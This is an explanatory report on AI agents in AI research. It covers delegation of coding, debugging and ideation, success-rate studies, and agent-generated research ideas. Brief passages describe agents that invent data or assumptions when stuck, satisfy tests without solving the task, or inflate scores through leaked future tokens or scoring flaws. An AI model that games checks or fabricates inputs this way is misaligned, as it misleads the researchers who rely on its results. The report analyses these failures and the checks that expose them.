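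Outsiders have had one chance to compare such claims with the company's internal evidence, when Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff over 11 weeks in 2026. METR found that human researchers remain in control and that AI contributes mostly as their research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

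These conclusions are consistent with an index that places much of the work at level 3 and none at level 5, but readers cannot check them in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Toner and colleagues had already warned that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The assessment improves on this because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings relied on it.

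### Who makes the decisions

A person can specify every step for an agent to carry out, or name a goal and let the agent work out how to reach it. These two ways of dividing a task look the same in token counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to tell them apart in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026.

The roughly 235,000 people in the study were not mainly AI researchers. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions, and software-related jobs formed the largest group. That group would include most AI researchers, but far more ordinary programmers. Business and finance came next, followed by arts and media, management, and the sciences. The study is still useful here because it measures decisions directly, unlike the companies' figures on their own staff.

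A language model read each session and listed its meaningful decisions. It labelled a decision as planning if it concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished, and as execution if it concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. It then judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

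In the attention project, limiting each token to attending to the nearest 1,000 tokens and requiring a 10% saving in training time would be planning decisions, while choosing which file to edit would be an execution decision. If a session contained 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a researcher who made the average share of each would make seven planning decisions and eight execution decisions. That is 30% of the total, but it includes most of the decisions that set the project's direction.

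The 70% figure may understate people's share of planning, since someone usually decides to start a project before the session begins. But the study leaves out non-interactive use, in which agents work without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says such use is a substantial part of all activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in it. The classifier also counts every decision equally, whether it concerns a variable's name or the purpose of the whole program.

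A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a test. It took about eight actions per turn when people kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew the subject of the task well got more work out of each instruction. Claude rated their expertise from the transcripts on a five-point scale. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. AI researchers who use an agent in their own field probably resemble the experts. But much of the difference may come from the tasks that experts choose. When Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations, using similar models, each step up the scale was associated with 13% more output.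 That is about 60% more from novice to expert, compared with more than 400% in the raw figures.

Over the whole study period, 25% of sessions were mainly for writing code, 26% for fixing it, and 5% for testing it or directing other agents. Operating software, which includes running pipelines and monitoring systems, accounted for 17%. Another 14% were for planning or exploring existing code, and 13% for data analysis, presentations and documents. Between October and April, the share for fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software grew from 14% to 21% and the combined share for analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%.

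This resembles the trend at OpenAI, where agents have moved from writing code into the work around it. It does not necessarily mean that code has fewer bugs. Each session counts under one category, so if an agent introduces and fixes a bug while building something new, that work counts as building.

### What people hand over and what they keep

The table sorts these findings by Epoch AI's phases. The entries for design and communication rely largely on general users of Claude Code, and the others mainly on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column also reflects Anthropic's view that people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, deciding which findings to believe and recognising when to abandon an approach. The boundaries are loose, and a researcher short of time may hand over more than the table shows.

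| Phase | Tasks that people typically delegate | What people mostly keep |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Little so far; agents may offer background or compare options | Research priorities, the allocation of compute, whether to continue |
| Design | Working out the technical steps towards a goal that someone has set | The goal, the general approach, what counts as success |
| Build | Research and infrastructure code, bug fixes, tests, postponed cleanup, a first review of changes | Direction and final approval |
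| Run | Monitoring, finding the cause of a crash, questions about the cluster | Whether to scale up or pause |
| Analyze | Reading logs, processing data, investigating an odd result | Which results to trust, when to give up on an approach |
| Communicate | Drafts of documents and presentations | What to conclude and what to do about it |

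## How does a delegated engineering task run, and when does delegating pay?

Handing a task to an agent saves time only if writing the request and checking the result take less time than doing the task, so the best tasks to hand over are those whose results are quick to check.

### From request to accepted result

Suppose the researcher in the attention project asks an agent to write the new attention function. If the request only says "add windowed attention", the agent has to guess whether the window of 1,000 tokens includes the current token, whether every layer should use the window, and whether changing the baseline is allowed. A better request settles these points, names the files that the agent must leave alone, and defines success. Success could mean that the new function gives the same output as the old one when the window covers the whole text, and that a training step takes less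 time. Writing such a request may take only 15 minutes once the researcher has made these decisions.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) list several reasons why research engineering is hard to delegate. Descriptions of research rarely specify every detail of the code. Much of the work is setup, such as configuring software and finding the right datasets. Useful feedback comes only after an experiment has run, and a poor result may come from the data, the code, the settings, the machines or a misreading of the request.

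The agent first searches the codebase for the attention function and everything that calls it. It may find that the text-generation program uses the function slightly differently, which the researcher had forgotten. It then drafts a plan. The researcher can ask to see the plan before the agent edits anything, because a one-minute correction to a line in the plan can save an afternoon of correcting finished code.

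Then the agent writes a first version and runs it. Suppose this version crashes because it works only on texts whose length is a multiple of 1,000. The agent finds the faulty line from the error message and pads the shorter texts, and the next run gets further. On a long job, the agent also needs to remember what it has tried. Chen and colleagues built a system in which several agents record plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files and consult them later. When they removed these files, the proportion of machine-learning contests in which the system earned a medal fell by 32 percentage points. The removal hurt later rounds of improvement more than the first working version.

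Once the code runs, the agent tests it. One test compares the outputs of the old and new functions with the window set to the full 8,000 tokens. Another changes a token late in the text and checks whether any earlier output changes, which would reveal the leak of future tokens described above. A third times a training step. It helps if the researcher specifies some of the tests, because an agent that misunderstood the request may build the same misunderstanding into the code and its tests.

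Finally, the researcher reads the changed lines, reruns the most important tests and either accepts the work or sends it back. An agent can do some of this reading. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful extra check.

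Readable code takes less time to review. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

### A crash that took two hours to trace

Anthropic also describes a real task that an engineer handed over with much less preparation. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and some text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

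The engineer decided the problem was worth solving, gave it to Claude, and provided the access. Claude found the method itself. But the problem suited an agent unusually well, because a job either crashes or keeps running, so each trial had a clear result. Testing settings one by one is also tedious work that a person would do slowly. Because Claude could reproduce the crash at will, the engineer had good reason to believe the explanation without repeating the search.

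The company picked this case as an example, and nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. The two-hour figure also leaves out the risk of giving an agent access to a live cluster, where changing settings can interrupt other people's work.

### When a program keeps the score

In 2024, Owen's interviewees disagreed about performance engineering, which means making working code more efficient. Agents have since achieved some of their most impressive results in this area, mainly because a program can measure each attempt and nobody has to read the failed ones.

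Anthropic repeats one such test whenever it releases a model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

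Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs would not become 52 times faster. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. The comparison with a person is still limited, because someone with a whole week might get well beyond 4 times. The test shows great progress within a year on a task with a clear goal and a reliable score.

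Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a similar setup called autoresearch in March 2026. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent could modify a 630-line training program. Instructions in a text file covered what to do, what not to change and when to stop. In each round of the loop, according to VentureBeat, the agent forms a hypothesis, edits the code, trains a small model for about five minutes and measures its loss on text kept out of training. It keeps the change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise.

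In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. Karpathy applied these to a larger model, and the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* adds that he had spent months tuning his setup by hand, but a single overnight run still found adjustments he had missed.

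Only about 3% of the changes in the two-day run were worth keeping. That success rate would be too low for most work, but here each failure took a few minutes of computing and none of Karpathy's time. Testing on the larger model was an important check, because anyone who tries 700 changes against the same measurement will keep a few that improved it by chance, and those are unlikely to carry over to another model.

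Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Kahn explains that those methods mostly choose what to try by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that earlier searches over model designs were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments in the same way. A comparison of the two approaches with equal computing time would show how much the language model adds.

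Google's AlphaEvolve combines the two approaches. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives the system instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores code. Language models propose changes to programs in a database, the system compiles and scores the results, and only the best correct programs go back into the database for further changes. The system also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes the quality of the proposals to the large amount of algorithm code and technical literature in the models' training data.

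One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller blocks, and its speed depends on how they are divided. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the paper that announced the system, reports that a better way of dividing them made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel probably took up only about 5% of training time. Still, 1% of a very large training run is a lot of compute, and optimising such a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

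By May 2026, Google regularly used AlphaEvolve in its infrastructure work, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a problem people had previously spent months on. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These success stories come from the developer and omit how often the system failed and how long people spent writing evaluators.

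Agents can also work this way on whole machine-learning problems. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. With up to 12 hours per contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did well enough for a medal on 77% of them using one set of tools and 73% using another. The final score came from answers the agents could not see, which matters because an agent that can see its own score may find ways to raise it that do not carry over to new data.

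### How often agents succeed at work

Few real tasks come with a program that can score the result, so Anthropic had a Claude model judge its employees' coding sessions to estimate how often agents succeed. The sessions were grouped by whether the task was trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. A session counted as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

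This standard is strict about corrections, but it may miss some mistakes. A bug that surfaces a week after the session would presumably not count against the session, nor would an error that both the agent and the judge overlooked. The mix of tasks also changes as people learn what to delegate, which Anthropic notes can move the rate in the short term. Still, only a very large change in that mix could explain a threefold rise.

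OpenAI also used an agent to group its researchers' tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. A researcher who delegates half a day's work should therefore expect interruptions, and has to stay familiar enough with the task to give useful directions.

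The two companies' success rates are not comparable. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 60 succeed (32 of them after an intervention), 20 fail and 20 have unclear outcomes. OpenAI leaves out the unclear cases and counts successes that needed intervention, so its method would give 75%. Anthropic's would give about 28%. Neither company has published a check of its classifier against the judgement of the people who asked for the work. Such a check would make the figures much easier to trust.

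People can use an agent constantly and still hand over little of their work completely. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which follows the company's staff from February to August 2025, found that the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while people's messages per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Yet most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to verify, boring or low-stakes, such as code for a single debugging session. The models have improved a good deal since then, so the share is probably higher now.

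### How delegated tasks fail

An agent that gets stuck may make something up to keep going. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a personal test in which agents must reproduce a workshop paper from its text. The original program is only about 500 lines long and evolves 3D shapes to look like an elephant or a record player. It selects the best shapes using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The agents had surprising trouble downloading and using CLIP, pursued false leads while debugging, and made wrong assumptions to get around an error. They were also bad at judging the finished shapes by eye. This is one person's experience with one paper, but the same failures can easily occur in larger projects.

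An agent can also satisfy a test without solving the problem. For example, the simplest way to write the windowed attention function is to compute all 32 million pairs and then discard the distant ones. This gives exactly the right output and passes every correctness test, but it saves no time, and saving time was the reason for the project. An agent that does this hasn't cheated, since it has met the written requirements.

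The same thing happens when a score is used to measure quality. Du and colleagues note that an agent's validation score, which it calculates on data set aside for checking, can be too high if the agent tuned its model too closely to those examples or if information about the answers leaked into the training data. They therefore gave their agent a tool for marking such results as unreliable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about AI, reports that a developer compressed a large model until parts of it used only 2 bits per number. The developer had to go back to 4 bits because the model could no longer call tools properly, although a test of size and speed alone would have favoured the 2-bit version.

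| Failure | In the attention project | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The agent cannot find the long documents, so it creates artificial ones and carries on | A request that tells the agent to stop if a file is missing; a look at the data |
| False lead | The agent blames a faulty chip and spends three hours moving the job between machines | A limit on time; a demand that it reproduce the fault before fixing it |
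| Passing the test without solving the problem | The new function computes every pair and discards most of them | A timing test |
| Forgotten instruction | The agent changes the baseline late in a long session | A list of changed files; write protection on the baseline |

Most of these checks take little time, but somebody has to think of them in advance. People who know the field well are more likely to do so, which may be one reason they get more out of each instruction.

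### A rule for when delegating pays

A simple sum shows how success rates and checking time combine. It is an illustration and not a finding from any study. Delegating saves time on average if

specifying time + checking time + (1 − *p*) × repair time < time to do it oneself

where *p* is the chance that the agent returns a usable result. Suppose the researcher needs 4 hours to do the task, another 4 hours to redo it if the agent fails, and 15 minutes to specify it.

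| Checking time | Chance of success needed to break even | Average time spent if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 13% | 1.7 hours |
| 45 minutes | 25% | 2.2 hours |
| 2.5 hours | about 69% | just under 4 hours |
| 3.75 hours | 100% | 5.2 hours |

An agent that fails nearly three times in four is still worth using if checking its work takes 45 minutes. But if checking takes 2.5 hours, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves only three minutes, and a faster way to check, such as a good set of tests, helps more than a better model. Karpathy could accept a success rate of 3% because setting up the measurement took effort only once, and after that the program did the checking.

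The decision to delegate was even easier for the crashing jobs. If the engineer would have needed 20 hours to fix them alone, and spent 15 minutes writing the request and an hour confirming the fix, delegating would have saved time on average with any chance of success above about 6%.

Undetected errors can cancel the benefit of delegating. In the case with 45 minutes of checking and a 70% chance of success, the total of 2.2 hours assumes that the researcher catches all of the 30% of results that are wrong. If 5% of all results are wrong but pass the check, and each causes 40 hours of extra work later because other experiments relied on it, these errors add 2 hours to the average task. The repairs they avoid save only 0.2 hours, so the total rises to 4 hours and the whole benefit disappears. Doubling the checking time to 1.5 hours would be worthwhile if it cut the undetected errors to 1%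 of results, since the total would then be about 3.3 hours.

But people also make mistakes that nobody notices. If the researcher's own code had the same 5% chance of a hidden error, doing the task by hand would take an average of 6 hours, counting the time lost to such errors, and delegating would still save 2 hours. Whether delegating pays therefore depends on whether agents make more hidden errors than the people they replace, or errors that reviewers are worse at spotting.

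The sum also leaves out interventions during the task, the cost of running the agent, and the other work the researcher can do in the meantime. It doesn't fit tasks that nobody would otherwise do, which made up 27% of the work that staff did with Claude in Anthropic's 2025 study. For example, an interactive chart that a researcher would never have built by hand is worth delegating if the chart is worth more than the time spent requesting and checking it.

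### Does the researcher still understand the result?

A more serious objection, raised by one of Owen's participants, is that writing the code is part of how researchers come to understand an experiment. A researcher who writes the attention function by hand learns which pairs it computes and what happens at the edge of the window. If the loss later looks odd, that researcher has some idea where to look, while one who only approved the code has to read it first.

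Some people who delegate a lot describe this loss. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer quoted in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These two remarks don't show how common the problem is, but both come from people who know the tools well.

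Delegation also saves less time when the researcher understands the code less well. If checking takes 45 minutes and unfamiliar code raises the time to repair a failed task from 4 hours to 6, the chance of success needed to break even rises from 25% to 50%. Checking the next task may also take longer, because the researcher knows less about the code it builds on.

But working by hand doesn't guarantee understanding. Karpathy knew his small training program very well and still overlooked improvements that an agent found overnight, some of which depended on how several settings interact. Agents can also produce results that people can study. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule for its data centres in readable code that engineers can inspect and debug, and that the rule has recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

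The objection is also much stronger for some code than for other code. Finding a debugging flag that crashes jobs teaches a researcher almost nothing about attention, and neither does writing a plotting script. But a mistake in the attention function changes what the experiment tests. A cautious researcher could delegate everything else and either write that function by hand or read every line of the agent's version and predict the result of each test before running it. This would save less time, but the extra work would go into the part of the project where a hidden error would do the most damage.

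## How are agents used to find research ideas, and how good are the ideas?

Researchers also ask agents what to study or try next, although planning makes up very little of the text that agents produce for OpenAI's researchers. This advice is harder to judge than code. A test can show within seconds that a new attention function is wrong, but it may take weeks of work to find out whether an idea was good. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks focus more on software engineering than on generating and prioritising ideas.

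Ideation, the work of producing, refining and ranking ideas, includes at least five different uses of an agent.

| Use | What the researcher might ask in the attention project | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Has anyone limited attention to nearby tokens, and what went wrong? | The agent misses a paper or misreads one |
| Brainstorming | How else could we make attention cheaper? | Many versions of the same few ideas |
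| Criticising a plan | What could make this comparison misleading? | Plausible objections that don't matter |
| Ranking candidate ideas | Which of these twenty changes should we test first? | A preference for ideas that read well |
| Choosing the next experiment | The loss rose slightly, so what should we check now? | A reasonable step in the wrong direction |

An agent that searches the literature needs to read more than abstracts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it again when the order of the ideas was swapped, so scores could fall well below 50%. Without related papers, the model got 42% right. Abstracts of related papers lowered the score to 39% and biased the model towards older ideas, while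 summaries of the whole papers raised it to 53%.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. An agent that criticises plans may therefore notice that the attention project needs longer test documents but miss that the idea is already well known.

### From 4,000 ideas to a handful

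Brainstorming systems usually generate many ideas, remove the duplicates, rank the rest and test only the best. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a simple agent of this kind, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It first collected up to 120 papers on a topic and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas. Each time, its context included ten of the highest-scoring papers, the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repetition.

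The instruction did not work well. To find duplicates, the agent converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discarded any idea too similar to an earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 remained. Each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, so another 4,000 would have added few new ones.

The agent ranked the remaining proposals by comparing them in pairs, because models are poor at predicting a proposal's score but better at picking the stronger of two. Si and colleagues tested this on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and Claude picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71% of the time. Comparing every possible pair of 200 proposals would take 19,900 comparisons, so the agent instead ran a five-round tournament in which each proposal was compared with others that had similar records. This takes 500 comparisons and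 leaves about six proposals unbeaten. But if the ranker is right 71% of the time, the best proposal has only about a 19% chance of being among them.

The ranker did much worse on new ideas. Si and colleagues had experts rate a set of ideas and tested whether models could distinguish the top quarter from the bottom quarter. The best model was right 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The experts were not much more consistent with each other. When half of them picked the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 72% for reviewers of ICLR papers on language models.

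Newer model judges may be better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model choosing between pairs of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The sample was small, and the model's true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A finished report also gives a judge more information than a bare idea. Agreement with experts doesn't prove that the judge is right, since experts and models may like the same impressive-sounding proposals. *HindSight* (2026) lists two further biases of model judges, toward longer text and toward their own output.

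Ranking ideas is the hard step because it requires predicting an experiment's result from a description. Generating another idea takes almost no effort, and removing duplicates is simple arithmetic. Testing ideas is much more reliable than ranking them, but it can take a researcher more than a hundred hours per idea.

### How experts rated the ideas before and after testing

Si and colleagues built their agent for the first large comparison of research ideas from models and from experts. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and paid each of them $300 to write one idea within ten days. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as mathematics, safety and bias. The agent also produced an idea on each person's topic. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style to make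 its source harder to guess, and 79 experts rated the proposals without being told who wrote them.

On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores and had almost no correlation with their feasibility scores.

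The comparison was also somewhat unfair to people. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent's proposals had ranked above around 200 others on the same topic. A researcher choosing a year's work would presumably think for longer than the writers' average of 5.5 hours.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the agent and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the idea.

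| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the agent's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The agent's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but this difference is not statistically significant when each project counts once. The study therefore shows that the agent's ideas looked better on paper than they were, but not whether they were worse than the human ideas.

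Some of the drop came from unrealistic plans. Six of the agent's proposals called for human evaluation, for instance by native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But removing those six projects did not change the conclusions. More importantly, the first reviewers often assumed a method would work, while the later ones could see that it hadn't. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experiments.

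Selection may explain another part of the gap. An agent that picks the most attractive of 200 proposals will tend to pick those whose descriptions most overstate their merit, so their ratings should fall once the ideas are tested. The human proposals were not selected this way. If this explanation is right, ratings would also fall for people who each wrote 200 ideas and submitted the one that sounded best, and a better ranker would shrink the gap even if the agent's ideas stayed the same.

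### Have newer models closed the gap?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old and far behind current models, so neither study is a good guide to what agents can suggest today. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of either study with 2026 models. The closest work is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents' proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish.

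Zhong and colleagues had agents based on six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI. The agents could search the literature up to the end of 2025. The researchers then compared each part of the proposals, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan, with papers from 2026. Human papers scored only 11–14% for overlap with each other, depending on the area, and the agents' proposals reached about 18% of that level on average. For citing the same literature, they reached 26% of the human level. The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

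A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that everyone has overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The agents' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and trailed furthest in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This fits the earlier finding that ideas can seem novel without being effective. But the comparison favours people, because a paper usually appears only after someone has tested the idea and found the result worth publishing. The six models also include cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

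Experiments can also replace much of the ranking of ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had models from late 2025 propose 50 or 80 ideas at a time, turn each into code and run it. The models then used the results to propose variations on the successful ideas as well as new ones. Within ten rounds, one search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, the best idea cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard needed only 2.1 minutes.

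Even with this procedure, someone still had to judge the ideas. Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that score well, which improved its average idea but not its best one. The model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. During development, some experiments also scored well by giving the attention mechanism access to future tokens, the same fault that the researcher in the attention project has to test for.

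### Predicting which of two ideas will work

If a model could predict results from descriptions of ideas, researchers could skip many failed experiments. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to do this with 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, each labelled with the idea that had scored higher on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's training data ended. Combined with the literature search described above, the trained model picked the better idea 77% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, were right only about half the time.

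For comparison, 25 NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen using the correct answers, raises the experts' score to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than they would spend before committing to a project.

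Published papers are a biased source of training data because ideas that fail completely seldom appear in them. A paper's new method also usually beats the older ones in it, so a model could score well just by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested the trained model on projects that were unpublished at the time, from the study in which researchers carried out other people's and an agent's ideas. The model was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%) between an idea and the standard method it was meant to improve on. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

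More recent work suggests that a small model can learn this skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on results from public leaderboards. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

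A researcher who used a model with 64% accuracy to choose the better idea in 20 pairs would be right about 13 times, compared with 10 by guessing. That would be valuable if testing each idea takes a hundred hours. But the models only predict which idea will score higher on an already chosen benchmark, not whether a higher score on it is worth having.

### Suggesting what to try when an agent is stuck

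Ideas also matter in the middle of a project, when the first version works and nobody knows how to improve it. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MLE-Ideator, a system of two agents. The first writes and runs the code. When it stops making progress, it can ask the second for help, describing the problem and what it has already tried. The second agent reads the project's history and replies with an assessment, one next step and a reason for it.

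Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 51 past machine-learning contests, with scores from 0 for the worst human entry to 100 for the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 50.6 alone and 58.5 with a second copy of itself as adviser. The advice raised the average cost of a run from $0.90 to $1.40.

They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as the adviser. In each of 1,000 situations from ten other contests, it proposed several actions, the coding agent tried them, and the adviser received a reward for any that improved the score. Training raised the score for the best of three attempts at each contest from 56.6 to 63.1, a relative gain of 11.5%. The average score across attempts rose about 10%, from 53.2 to 58.4, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training also shifted the adviser's suggestions away from changing the model and towards preparing the data, which tended to help more.

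Some of the benefit of an adviser has little to do with its ideas. On 22 easier contests, Claude averaged 69.7 alone and 80.1 with an adviser. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the adviser with a fixed message to keep improving the solution, the average was 75.0, which is about half of the adviser's gain. A fixed message that there were no suggestions brought no improvement. Much of an adviser's value may therefore be that it stops the agent giving up too early, and current agents may need this encouragement less than these older models did.

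A longer search needs a way to track dozens of ideas and the experimental results for each. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar ideas, ranks the groups and the ideas within them, and sends a few ideas to coding agents at the same time. It gives some agents promising directions and others neglected ones. After each round it updates the rankings and adds new ideas, for example by combining two that worked or repairing one that failed.

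AIM also checks whether the code matches the idea. Suppose an agent receives the idea of limiting attention to nearby tokens but speeds up the program by changing how it uses memory. Without the check, AIM would attribute the speedup to limiting attention and propose more ideas like it. Instead, it rewrites the description of the idea to match what the agent tested. It discards the result if the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring or solved the wrong task.

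Across two groups of programming and model-building tasks, ten in all, AIM beat the strongest earlier system by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points. It reached that system's best score up to 3.1 times faster. The gains are modest, and each task came with a program that could score the result. Choi and colleagues argue that managing ideas this way helps most when many directions are plausible but only a few are good, as is the case in much of AI research.

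### Can a model choose a better next step than a researcher?

The next experiment often depends on a surprising result from the last one. Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step, using its researchers' own sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. The sessions dealt with open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave different Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

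Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%, or about 83 of the 129. But all 129 came from moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

A rough calculation combines the two results. If a researcher goes astray at one decision in five and chooses well at the rest, the model's suggestion would be better at about 29% of decisions (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if the researcher went astray at more than two-thirds of decisions. Real sessions also include many decisions that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the true figure could be quite different. The 20% also makes the model look worse than it is, because a suggestion that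 matches a good researcher's choice cannot count as better.

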